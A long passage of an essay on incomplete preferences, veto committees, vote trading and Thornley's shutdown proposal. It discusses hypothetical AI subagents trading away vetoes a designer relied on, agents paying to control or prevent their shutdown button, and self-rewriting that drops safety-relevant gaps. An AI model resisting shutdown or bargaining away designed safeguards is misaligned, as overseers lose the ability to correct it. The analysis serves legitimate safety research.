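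A committee that doesn't already behave like a utility maximizer therefore has a contract available that would benefit all its members, so only a maximizer is stable under such contracts. The same reasoning gives a single agent with gaps in its preferences a reason to rewrite itself, although several writers dispute that such an agent must ever close the gaps. When there are many gaps at once, the members must also bargain over which single ranking to adopt. Wentworth and Lorell say that gains would go unclaimed only if bargaining broke down.

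They present this as the core of an idea rather than a rigorous proof, and they list its weak points. One is that the members are inconsistently short-sighted. They judge each offer only by whether the new pizza is better than the old one, yet they sign a contract entirely for the sake of later offers. A far-sighted committee might accept a mushroom pizza it doesn't want because nearby vegetarians will swap a sausage pizza for it. To cover far-sighted members, the argument has to count what the committee can later swap a pizza for as part of that pizza's value.

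But those values change. A mushroom pizza becomes less valuable as the time to find a vegetarian runs out, or when the members learn that few vegetarians are around. A contract that fixes a ranking now could turn out badly later, so the members would have to agree on a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible course of events.

The members may also disagree about which offers will come. In the earlier example, where the committee starts with mushroom or anchovy and gets one offer, suppose David thinks that 80% of offers are pepperoni and John thinks that 40% are. By David's estimate, he gains only if his veto lapses less than half as often as John's. By John's estimate, he gains only if David's veto lapses more than three-quarters as often as John's, so no lottery over these two vetoes suits both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might rescue the deal, since the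 members can bet on the offers they disagree about. If David instead thought 40% and John 80%, a deal would be easier to reach than if they agreed.

If the argument applied to real markets, traders' preferences would merge into those of one maximizer, which economists call a representative agent, but most economists say that real markets have none. Wentworth and Lorell reply that traders must then be missing out on gains, and that a third party could earn a share of them by designing contracts to capture them. Yet financial firms have long had strong reasons to look for such contracts, so the fact that these gains remain unclaimed is some evidence that the contracts cost more to arrange and enforce than they bring in. Members of one AI system might make and enforce such agreements much more easily, particularly if they can inspect each other's code or alter their shared machinery so that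 a promise can't be broken.

### The designer has no seat at the table

Wentworth and Lorell wrote the essay partly because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to make an AI system willing to be shut down. They concluded that their argument is bad news for any safety scheme of this kind unless someone finds a way around it. The difficulty for a committee with vetoes is that a contract only has to benefit the members, and the designer who gave them the vetoes is not a party to it.

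Suppose a company builds a system to run a chemical plant, with one member that minimizes recorded accidents and another that maximizes output. The safety member vetoes a new process that would add 10 units of output and 0.1 expected accidents a year. The output member vetoes a stricter inspection routine that would reduce output by 5 units and prevent 0.3 expected accidents a year. Together, the two changes would add 5 units and prevent 0.2 accidents, so both members agree to the package. But the new process also carries a small risk of a kind of disaster that the accident records don't cover. The designer was counting on the safety member to block anything so unfamiliar, but it had vetoed the process only because of the 0.1 expected accidents, which the inspection routine more than offsets.

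A designer who cared only about recorded accidents and output would have welcomed the package. The deal does damage because the members' utility functions leave out something else the designer cares about, and the fear of such omissions was a main reason for having vetoes. A member with the wrong utility function may still block a harmful change by luck. But if it can trade its veto by contract, it will give up the veto for anything worth more to it, by its own utility function, than blocking the change.

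A committee can lose its vetoes without its members negotiating or agreeing to anything. Wentworth and Lorell point out that short-sighted preferences may come from a designer, from evolution or from stochastic gradient descent (the usual method of training a neural network), any of which could take the future into account even when the members don't. A training process that scored David and John's committee by the average utility of its final pizza would favour versions of the committee that had dropped the two vetoes.

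### When legislators trade votes

Committee members often trade support, a practice political scientists call logrolling. Some economists in the 1960s defended it as a way for voters to trade influence on matters they care little about for influence on matters they care about a lot. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, accepted that each trade helps the traders but showed that it can harm everyone else, so everybody may end up worse off when everybody trades.

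*Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), a survey of the theory, works through an example with three voters, six proposals and majority rule. It uses these numbers for what each voter gains or loses if a proposal passes.

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

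Without trading, every proposal passes by two votes to one, and each voter gets 2 in total. Voter 2 then trades its vote on X for voter 3's vote on Y. Both proposals fail, so each trader loses a proposal worth 2 but avoids one worth −4, a net gain of 2, while voter 1 loses 6. Next, voters 1 and 2 make the same kind of trade on W and Z, and then voters 1 and 3 do so on T and V.

| Total for | No trades | After X and Y | After W and Z | After T and V |
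|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

Every trade brings each trader 2 and costs the bystander 6. All three voters finish below where they started.

This result assumes that voters trade only in pairs, give up their votes for good and judge each trade as if the ballot came right after it. The survey also reports a theorem by Casella and Palfrey for groups of any size. When such groups can trade, some sequence of trades always reaches an allocation of votes that no group wants to change, and the outcome is Pareto optimal. A Pareto optimal outcome can still be bad for one voter. In the example, one such sequence begins with the same trade on X and Y, after which voters 2 and 3 trade again, on W and V. Only Z and T pass. Voters 2 and 3 end with 5 each and voter 1 with −8, and no further trade can help voter 1 without hurting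 one of the others. Foresight doesn't solve the problem either, because the survey finds cases where voters who judge a trade by where the whole chain of trades will end have no stable allocation to reach.

### The same trades under a veto

If the committee needs unanimous consent, the same six proposals all fail, because each has one opponent who vetoes it, and everyone gets 0. Suppose voter 2 offers to lift the veto on Y if voter 3 lifts the veto on X. Each would gain 2 from one proposal and lose 4 from the other, so neither wants the deal, though voter 1 would gain 6 from it without giving up anything. If all three voters lifted all their vetoes, each would get 2.

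In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Uslaner and Davis (1975) extended the work of Riker and Brams to unanimity. They found that the trades that would make everyone better off are not worthwhile for the members who have to make them, and that the member who stays out benefits. They also suggest that the time and effort needed to reach a decision are a more serious obstacle under unanimity than under majority rule, and that they depend on the size of the group.

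A veto therefore blocks the piecemeal deals that cause the harm in a majority committee, and in this example it blocks the useful ones too. It doesn't block a contract that covers the whole committee at once, such as the one between David and John, who are their committee's only members. In a larger committee, the vetoes may survive while the members can manage only small deals and disappear once they can negotiate one that includes everyone.

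If the members replace their vetoes with majority rule, whoever writes the proposals may be able to exploit them. Casella and Macé describe a result by Câmara and Eguia in which each of three voters favours a different project, worth 3 to that voter and −2 to each of the others. A majority would reject any of the projects on its own, so the person who sets the agenda cuts each project in half and proposes three bills, each combining halves of two projects. Every bill gives two voters 0.5 each and takes 2 from the third, so all three pass and each voter ends up with −1. Under unanimity, the voter who stood to lose 2 would have vetoed each bill.

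*Vote trading* (McKelvey and Ordeshook, 1980) reports ninety bargaining experiments with groups of three and five people. Participants could make binding commitments in eighteen of them. In nine of those eighteen, the group first traded its way to an outcome even though another would have been better for some participants and worse for none. Five of the nine groups later corrected the mistake. The experiments without binding commitments gave little support to the paradox, and six of seven trials of one three-person game ended in outcomes the paper calls equitable. Eighteen trials are few, but harmful trading did appear when promises were binding, as they must be for Wentworth and Lorell's contracts.

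### Buying control

Members can also sell their votes for money. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) studies a committee whose members can trade votes before deciding one question by majority rule. Ordinary market theory fails here because there may be no price at which the number of votes for sale equals the number wanted. Suppose Maud and Mary want one alternative, worth 10 to Maud and 12 to Mary, and Eve wants the other, worth 30 to her. Eve needs only one more vote. Once she has it, the remaining vote is worthless and its owner will sell it at any price above zero, so at any positive price Eve would pay, more votes are for sale than she wants. At a price of zero, Eve wants a vote but nobody gains by selling one.

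Casella and colleagues avoid this problem by letting members randomize between buying and selling and requiring supply to equal demand only on average. Each member knows its own preferences and thinks the others are equally likely to be on either side. For a committee with an odd number of members, *n*, they find an equilibrium in which everyone except the two members with the most at stake offers to sell. The member with the most at stake tries to buy (*n* − 1)/2 votes, which would give it a bare majority with its own. The member with the second most at stake chooses at random between trying to buy the same number and offering to sell. (When the two have nearly equal stakes, both randomize.) Whenever trade takes place, one member ends up with a majority and decides alone. The chance that nobody trades is at most 1 in (*n* + 1)².

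Control is cheap in this equilibrium. Unless the top two stakes are very close, the price of a vote is the runner-up's stake divided by *n* + 1. For Eve, Mary and Maud, the price is 12/4 = 3, so Eve pays 3 to control a decision worth 30 to her. In one of the nine-person markets that Casella and colleagues tested, the two largest stakes were 753 and 501. The predicted price was 50 per vote, so a majority should have cost about 200.

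Whether the committee as a whole gains depends on how unequal the stakes are. If one member cares far more than the rest, letting it decide may be better than a majority vote. But in a large enough committee the market always does worse, because a member's chance of being the one who decides falls as 1/*n*, while its chance of casting the decisive vote under majority rule falls only as 1/√*n*. With 501 members, the market beats majority rule only if the largest stake is at least about 20 times the average of the others, excluding the second-largest.

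The experiment took place at the California Institute of Technology in June 2009. Four sessions had five students each, four had nine, and each session ran for 20 rounds. In every round the participants had two minutes to trade votes over a computer network, and then the software cast their votes. One of the two participants with the highest stakes ended up with a majority of the votes in 62.5% of the rounds with five people but in only 10% of those with nine. In the last quarter of each session, when the participants had the most experience, the figures were 80% and 20%, though these come from just 20 rounds for each committee size. Prices started above the predicted range and fell toward it. Casella and colleagues think that two minutes may have been too short for the larger groups, where a buyer had to collect four votes instead of two.

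Control was also harder to acquire when several people had high stakes and bid against each other. In nine-person committees with such stakes, neither of the two people with the highest stakes ever got a majority. Participants earned less than they would have under plain majority voting whenever stakes were bunched near the top. When one or two people had much more at stake than the rest, participants earned slightly more than under majority voting, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four markets.

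All this applies to decisions that go entirely to whoever holds a majority. Casella and Macé also describe a model by Xefteris and Ziros in which a side with 60% of the votes gets 60% of what it wants. In that model, trading leaves nobody worse off on average than a ban on trading would if the voters don't know each other's preferences, but it can still do harm if they do. A composite agent that divides resources by influence weight is closer to this model than to a majority vote, and its members probably know a good deal about each other.

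Vetoes should be harder to buy up than votes. Under majority rule, a vote loses its value once someone else has control, which is why members accept so little for theirs. A veto keeps its value even if all the others have lapsed, because one objection is enough to stop a change. In a committee of five, a member that wants to make any change it likes must buy the other four vetoes, whereas under majority rule it would need only two more votes. The last member to sell can demand most of what control is worth. The buyer also has to compensate every member that would otherwise object, so no member sells at a loss by its own estimate. But that estimate covers only the changes the member can foresee. A member that permanently gives up its veto agrees to the terms before it knows what changes the others will make, and it can't object when it finds out.

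## Whether a veto-based agent must complete its preferences

Wentworth and Lorell think any agent with incomplete preferences, not just a committee, has a reason to complete them, because otherwise it will sometimes end up with less than it could have had. Elliott Thornley, whose shutdown proposal prompted their essay, replied that this holds only for agents that follow one decision rule, the short-sighted veto.

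### Two money pumps

David and John's committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom but does not rank anchovy against either, because David likes anchovy best and John likes it least. In the usual notation, pepperoni is A+, mushroom is A and anchovy is B.

Suppose the committee holds a pepperoni pizza (A+) and someone offers to swap it for anchovy (B). The committee has no preference between the two, so its preferences allow the swap. They also allow a second swap, of the anchovy for mushroom (A). If the committee makes both swaps, both members would have been better off keeping the pepperoni. Thornley calls this a single-souring money pump.

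In the single-sweetening money pump, the committee starts with a mushroom pizza and is offered anchovy. It is later offered pepperoni only if it accepts the anchovy, so a committee that refuses keeps its mushroom pizza and misses the pepperoni.

Neither pump forces the committee to do anything. An agent with cyclic preferences prefers every swap it makes, but the committee has no preference to guide it, so the outcome depends on the rule it uses to choose in such cases.

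A veto on every swap is one such rule. Economists call this rule inertia, which means that the agent leaves its default option only for something it prefers. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes this condition, which is due to Bewley. The rule defeats the souring pump because John vetoes the move from pepperoni to anchovy. But he also vetoes the move from mushroom to anchovy, so the sweetening pump works on the committee. Thornley grants that the veto rule leads to a dominated result here, meaning that another available result is better for both members.

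### Rules with memory and foresight

Thornley's simplest alternative only requires the agent to remember the options it has turned down. The agent can make any swap its preferences allow, but it never chooses something worse than an option it has already turned down. If it prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has given up pepperoni for anchovy, it refuses to swap the anchovy for mushroom.

The agent also has to look ahead to deal with the sweetening pump. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposes the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Under this rule, the agent compares whole sequences of swaps and drops a sequence if another leads to a result that is at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the sequences that remain.

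| Rule | Possible results when pepperoni comes first | Possible results when mushroom comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Make any swap the preferences allow | Pepperoni, anchovy or mushroom | Mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni |
| Veto each swap | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| Remember rejected options | Pepperoni or anchovy | Mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni |
| Caprice Rule | Pepperoni or anchovy | Anchovy or pepperoni |

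An agent that follows the Caprice Rule never ends up with mushroom in either money pump, so it doesn't need a contract to avoid that outcome. Its preferences remain incomplete, since it may choose anchovy on one occasion and pepperoni on the next.

The rule works only if the agent can foresee the offers. Thornley argues that a short-sighted agent has no reason to complete its preferences either, because it never learns that it could have had pepperoni. He compares it to someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won. The contract argument then applies only when something far-sighted, such as a designer or a training process, sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

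Even in that case, completing the preferences may not help. Suppose there are two equally likely pumps, one in which an agent that chooses A misses A+, and another in which an agent that chooses B misses B+. If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, it misses out with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 for any *p*. If the first pump has probability 0.6, always choosing B reduces the risk only to 0.4, while foresight would reduce it to zero.

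### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023) developed this reply into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also avoids sure losses and takes sure gains when its preferences would allow otherwise. Petersen calls an agent with both properties invulnerable.

His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans, which specify what the agent will do at every point it might reach. At each point the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from there, drops any that another plan strictly dominated earlier, and follows any plan that remains. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference.

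When nothing is uncertain, even short-sighted agents with such preferences are unexploitable. Invulnerability requires foresight, and Petersen proves that his rule is sufficient for agents that plan in different ways. For an agent that makes a fresh plan at every step, the proof requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proof needs no such condition for an agent that predicts its own later choices and works backward from them, though working backward isn't enough without the rule. An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it is invulnerable by construction, because it never follows a plan that was worse than another at the start.

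Petersen's theorems therefore refute the claim that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid dominated results, but they don't show that an agent can avoid such results while keeping its vetoes.

### Larger decision trees

Wentworth objected that an agent usually doesn't know which offers it will get. Small decision trees also leave out most possible trades, which amounts to giving those trades zero probability. He noticed that in Thornley's examples the agent was always indifferent to completing its preferences, and suspected this was because the added preferences would never affect its choices.

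Thornley answered by adding uncertainty to the tree. Suppose that an offer of pepperoni follows the swap to anchovy half the time, and that the committee would accept it. Giving up mushroom for anchovy is then an even gamble between pepperoni and anchovy. With the utilities from the earlier example, David's expected utility is 2.5 from the gamble and 1 from mushroom, while John's is 2 from either, so the committee prefers the gamble. If the offer comes only 40% of the time, John's expected utility from the gamble falls to 1.8. The committee then no longer ranks the gamble against mushroom, so neither choice is dominated. Petersen's theorems cover finite trees of any size with such chances. He adds that when an agent is wrong about which tree it faces, complete preferences don't protect it from the resulting mistakes.

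That answers Wentworth on gaps in preferences, but vetoes do worse in larger trees. If the committee holds mushroom and the only offer is anchovy, refusing is undominated. But suppose that, as in the earlier comparison of the vetoes with the contract, the committee starts with mushroom or anchovy and gets one offer of anchovy or pepperoni, with both starts equally likely and both offers equally likely. It always swaps mushroom for pepperoni, so it only has to decide on the other two swaps. A committee that plans before it knows which pizza it holds has four plans that don't randomize.

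| Plan | David expects | John expects | Ranking that fits the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps, as the vetoes require | 2.25 | 1.75 | None |
| Accept only mushroom to anchovy | 2.75 | 1.5 | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |
| Accept only anchovy to pepperoni | 2.0 | 2.25 | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2.0 | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |

Vetoing both swaps is the only dominated plan, since both members do better if the committee accepts both. Petersen's rule permits any of the other three plans. But each of those is consistent with some complete ranking, so once the agent has chosen one, it acts in this tree as a utility maximizer would.

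### Trammelling

Petersen uses "trammelling" for the possibility that an agent's choices gradually narrow its options until it acts as if its preferences were complete. He and Eric Chen argue that this doesn't happen when the agent knows its decision tree. Their example is a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could still have chosen the water.

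Trammelling can happen when the agent discovers options it hadn't thought of. Suppose the committee gives up pepperoni for anchovy, expecting no more offers, and is then offered mushroom. It doesn't rank anchovy against mushroom, so its preferences alone would allow either, but it must keep the anchovy because it has already given up pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom.

Petersen proves a limit on trammelling for trees without chance events. If no new options appear, there is no trammelling. If new options do appear, suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent ranks every pair within a class but no pair from different classes. The best option in each class then always remains open to the agent, so it can choose among at least as many options as there are classes.

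Few veto committees meet this condition. David and John's committee ranks a cheese pizza below both pepperoni and anchovy but doesn't rank pepperoni against anchovy, so its options don't divide into such classes. Two members who agree on some comparisons and disagree on others will usually produce this pattern.

Wentworth raised a different objection, that Petersen has moved the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks its plan, and that from then on the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the initial choice is still open. An agent that picks B from A, A+ and B today might pick A+ from the same three tomorrow, so it has no fixed preference for B. This is a good defence of gaps in preferences, but a designer who wants vetoes needs the committee to keep blocking particular changes after it has chosen a plan, and no permitted plan in the table above does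 that for both swaps.

### The agent and its members

Petersen pointed out in the same exchange that a group of subagents is different from a single agent whose preferences have gaps, and said that collusion between subagents is a major obstacle to producing such gaps with a group. Wentworth thought the two should behave alike. If the members of a group would trade their way to more complete preferences, he expected a single agent with the same gaps to commit itself to the same behaviour, though he said he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen asked for an example of a commitment that the agent itself, not just its negotiating members, would strictly prefer to following Petersen's rule.

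A committee can agree to a gamble even if it prefers neither possible outcome to a certain alternative. Suppose one member cares only about apples and the other only about oranges. They can have one apple and one orange for certain, or an even gamble between four apples and four oranges. Each member expects an average of two of their preferred fruit from the gamble and only one from the certain option, so both would sign a contract to take the gamble. Yet the committee ranks neither outcome of the gamble above the certain option, because either one leaves a member with nothing.

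Whether the agent as a whole should prefer the gamble depends on which principle it follows. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. It proves that this principle conflicts with the Independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes. A committee whose members vote by expected utility obeys Independence and takes the gamble. An agent that follows the paper's principle would not prefer the gamble, even though both members would gain in expectation.

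A rule can also suit the agent as a whole but hurt one of its members. In the sweetening pump, the Caprice Rule lets the committee swap mushroom for anchovy and stop there. John gets 1 from anchovy, compared with 2 from mushroom, so he expects the rule to leave him worse off unless the committee goes on to pepperoni at least half the time. He might agree to the rule if David promised to go on to pepperoni, but once they had the anchovy, David would have to give up a pizza worth 3 to him for one worth 2 to keep that promise.

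When a single agent keeps such a promise, the philosopher Edward McClennen called it resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains it as cooperation between an agent's present and future selves, and describes its psychological feasibility as a fundamental problem. In a committee, those future selves include a member who would gain by breaking the promise and can still use a veto to do so. Making the plan reliable means removing David's veto over that swap.

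Members may also fail to strike deals. Commenters on Wentworth and Lorell's essay mentioned the cost of making contracts and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, under which two parties with private information can't always complete trades that would benefit both. Another commenter pointed out that some choices are irreversible. If John would die in one outcome, no later offer could compensate him. Wentworth agreed that his argument weakens when the later trade has zero probability. Such gaps in the agent's preferences could last because trade fails, not because the members value them.

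### Gaps about when to shut down

Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He argues that complete preferences make this nearly impossible. If the agent is exactly indifferent between an early and a late shutdown, any small improvement to one of them gives it a reason to control the button. He therefore wants the agent to have a preferential gap between the two, meaning a lack of preference that survives such improvements.

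Thornley's 2025 version of the proposal is called POST-agency, where POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent has preferences between many lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one of two options if it always chooses that option, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

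With some further conditions, he derives what he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximizes expected utility but ignores how likely each length of life is. Suppose a short life is worth 3 and a long one 10, and the chance of an early shutdown is 90%. The agent could lower that chance to 10% by giving up 1 unit of utility, however long it lives. An ordinary maximizer would do this because it raises expected utility from 3.7 to 8.3. A neutral agent would refuse because it would get 2 instead of 3 in a short life and 9 instead of 10 in a long one. This reasoning doesn't rule out resistance that requires no loss of utility.

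A committee with the same gaps in its preferences might give up some value to control the shutdown button. Wentworth pictured the proposal as a committee whose members each care about only one shutdown time, and he worried that they would trade. Suppose one member values only short lives and the other only long ones. In half of all situations a long life is worth 10 and a short one 1, and in the other half these values are reversed. If the agent leaves the button alone and the two lengths are equally likely, each member expects 2.75. If the members agree to bring about whichever length is worth 10, each expects 5. They would therefore give up some value to control the button, sometimes to prevent a shutdown and sometimes to cause one.

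A neutral agent that knows its situation has no such reason, because controlling the button doesn't improve a life of either length. But if it chose its policy before knowing its situation and compared the average value of lives at each length, it would favour the same scheme, by 10 to 5.5. The proposal needs an agent that treats the chance of shutdown as beyond its control, which is how Thornley describes neutral agents.

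### Would the agent keep its gaps?

In 2023, Thornley admitted that an agent's indifference to completing its preferences "remains an issue". Filling a gap in its preferences never makes the agent do something it currently disprefers, so it has no reason to resist the change. One commenter observed that a simple tie-breaking rule would be enough to turn an agent with such gaps into a utility maximizer.

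In the 2025 version, Thornley addresses the worry that an agent will complete its preferences to protect itself from money pumps. He answers that it can instead use resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes preferences depend on past events, but he replies that a designer needs to know only that an agent can do it. Money pumps then give the agent no reason to complete its preferences.

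That removes one reason for the agent to change but doesn't give it a reason to stay the same. Under Thornley's definition, an agent with no preference about a change to itself chooses at random whether to make it. If it gets 100 chances to complete its preferences without any sacrifice, and has a 1% probability of taking each one, the probability that it eventually completes them is 63%. It is then unlikely to change back, because a far-sighted utility maximizer usually preserves its utility function. If rewriting required any sacrifice, the agent would leave the gaps in place, because a neutral agent doesn't give something up for a change that wouldn't improve its life at any given length. The design is therefore reflectively stable against rewrites that require a sacrifice, but not against accidental rewrites or those that require none.

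### Training the gaps

Thornley's training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. The agent can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between them on a schedule and has to randomize. He and his coauthors reported in 2025 that the method worked for simple reinforcement learning agents.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a later experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues. They trained deep reinforcement learning agents in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. They measured neutrality by

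−Σ Pr(length) · log₂ Pr(length),

which is highest when every available length is equally likely. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects in a life of a given length with the most it could have collected in that time. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

Thorstad objects that an agent can get a perfect score for usefulness and still lose a lot. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press the button to get five steps and collect 100 coins. An agent that always presses the button collects 100 coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5, yet both get a perfect score. The loss can be arbitrarily large. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

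He also doubts that the gaps are needed to prevent catastrophes. An agent with complete preferences might treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that continuing would do great harm, and might care about respecting the request. Thornley's theorem would then not imply that the agent has a reason to resist. This argument depends on the agent having roughly the right goals, but Thornley wants a safeguard for agents whose goals are wrong.

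The gridworld results show that a suitable reward can produce gaps of this kind. They don't show that an agent able to rewrite itself would keep them, and the gridworld agents have no members who could bargain the gaps away. *ShutdownMod* (2026), with Thornley as a corresponding author, tests the more immediate question of whether AI agents stop when asked to. It inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs and lets each agent check that the request is genuine. An agent could pass this test with either complete or incomplete preferences.

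## How a committee turns into a single utility maximizer

An agent can function with gaps in its preferences, but the members of a committee may still prefer to dissolve the committee. David and John's contract removes vetoes over two swaps, while a merger removes every veto. In a merger, the members build or become an agent with a single utility function and let it decide everything from then on. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what form that function must take under some plausible assumptions.

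### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem assumes that each member and the group as a whole satisfy the four axioms from the first section, and that they all use the same probabilities. It also assumes Ex-Ante Pareto, the principle that if every member ranks one gamble at least as high as another, so does the group, and if some member also ranks it strictly higher, the group does as well. Under these assumptions, the group ranks gambles by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities.

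*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this using an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0 for each of them. Suppose that an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Bob. The group has its own scale, on which a banana for each person is worth 1 and a coconut for each is worth 0. We can find what an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob are worth on that scale by comparing two gambles on a fair coin.

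| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | Coconuts for both |
| Second gamble | Apple for Ann, coconut for Bob | Coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. Neither prefers one gamble to the other, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the group doesn't either. A group that satisfies the axioms values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. Two coconuts are worth nothing, so the apple and strawberry together must be worth as much as the apple alone plus the strawberry alone.

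If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the group follows Ann's ranking. An apple for her is then worth 0.6*w*, where *w* is the group's value for giving her a banana and Bob a coconut. Similarly, a strawberry for Bob alone is worth 0.5*v*, where *v* is the corresponding value for Bob. Giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is therefore worth 0.6*w* + 0.5*v*, which is a weighted sum of the two members' utilities.

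The theorem does not determine *w* and *v*, except that they add up to 1 on this scale. "Equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the members' utility scales. If Ann multiplied all her utilities by ten, the group could divide her weight by ten and make the same choices.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss a standard objection, that these numbers describe choices between gambles and may not measure well-being. This matters less to the members of a composite agent than to a moral philosopher, because the members bargain over whatever their utility functions rank. Objections to the premises matter more here. Some critics accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but not for gambles. For example, someone who dislikes inequality might prefer the first gamble, in which Ann and Bob are always lucky or unlucky together. Other critics deny that a group has to satisfy Independence.

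A committee with vetoes doesn't meet the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, because its preferences are incomplete. The theorem describes the agent that a merger would produce if that agent satisfied the axioms, but it doesn't show that the members have a reason to merge.

### The argument from the Pareto frontier

Two members bargaining over a merger should reject it if another merger would be better for both. They will therefore end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither can do better without the other doing worse. Critch proved that every point on this frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, and that the weights stay fixed if the members share their beliefs. An agent that maximizes this sum can therefore deliver whichever point they agree on.

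For example, in the version of David and John's committee that starts with mushroom or anchovy and gets one offer, accepting both disputed swaps gives David 2.5 and John 2.0. With equal weights on the scales in their table, that totals 4.5. Accepting either swap alone totals 4.25, and vetoing both totals 4.0. Accepting both remains the best plan as long as neither member's weight is more than twice the other's.

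Some frontiers are flat, and then no choice of weights singles out a point between the ends. Suppose two members divide one unit of a resource. If each member's utility equals its share, their utilities always add up to 1 and the frontier is a straight line. If utility is the square root of the share, so that each further bit adds less, the frontier curves.

| Member 1's weight (out of 1) | Member 1's share, utility equal to share | Member 1's share, square-root utility |
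|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |

The members can reach any division on the curved frontier by adjusting the weights. On the flat one, a tiny change in weight moves the whole resource from one member to the other, and equal weights leave the agent indifferent between all divisions. If the resource can't be divided, such as a hat, the members can still flip a coin and build an agent that serves the winner.

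An example from the SL4 mailing list shows why a coin flip can matter when two AIs merge. One AI wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, the other wants at least 60% of it to be staples, and each gets utility 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Suppose a merged agent could succeed with paperclips 90% of the time and with staples 88% of the time. If it weighted the two utilities equally, it would always make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. If the AIs first flip a coin to choose the goal, the paperclip AI has a 45% chance of success and the staple AI has a 44% chance. Alternatively, if the merged agent weighted paperclips to staples in the ratio 88 to 90, it would be indifferent between the two projects, and a coin flip could break the tie.

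A member will sign only if it expects to do at least as well under the merger as in the committee, where members have vetoes. But it makes that comparison only once, when it signs. Afterward, the merged agent will harm any member if the weighted gain to the others is large enough.

### The geometric objective and the Independence axiom

No weighted sum makes a coin flip better than both of its outcomes, so members who want an even chance at the hat have to rely on a tie. The geometric objective instead multiplies the two expected utilities. If member 1 gets the hat with probability *p*, the product is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when either member is certain to get the hat and peaks at 0.25 when *p* = 1/2, so the group strictly prefers the coin flip. Members can also have unequal influence if each expected utility is raised to a power equal to that member's weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3,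 the best plan gives member 1 the hat 70% of the time.

This choice depends on the zero point of each member's utility function but not on its scale, since doubling one factor doubles the product for every plan. In the Nash bargaining solution, zero is the utility a member would get without an agreement, so each factor measures a member's gain from cooperating.

Scott Garrabrant defends this objective and accepts that it violates Independence. In his example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are choosing a city. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, and they have agreed to move there if he gets it. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his story.

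| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 10 |

If California is not an option, Boston has the higher product, 3 compared with 1.5 for Atlanta. Suppose the couple has to plan for the 20% chance that the California offer doesn't come. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 1.1 and Bob 8.2, for a product of 9.02. With Boston, they expect 1 and 8.6, for a product of 8.6. So the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but prefers Atlanta when each is combined with the same 80% chance of California. The independence axiom rules out this switch. Garrabrant considers it fair, because Bob already does so well in the California case that Alice should have her way in the other one.

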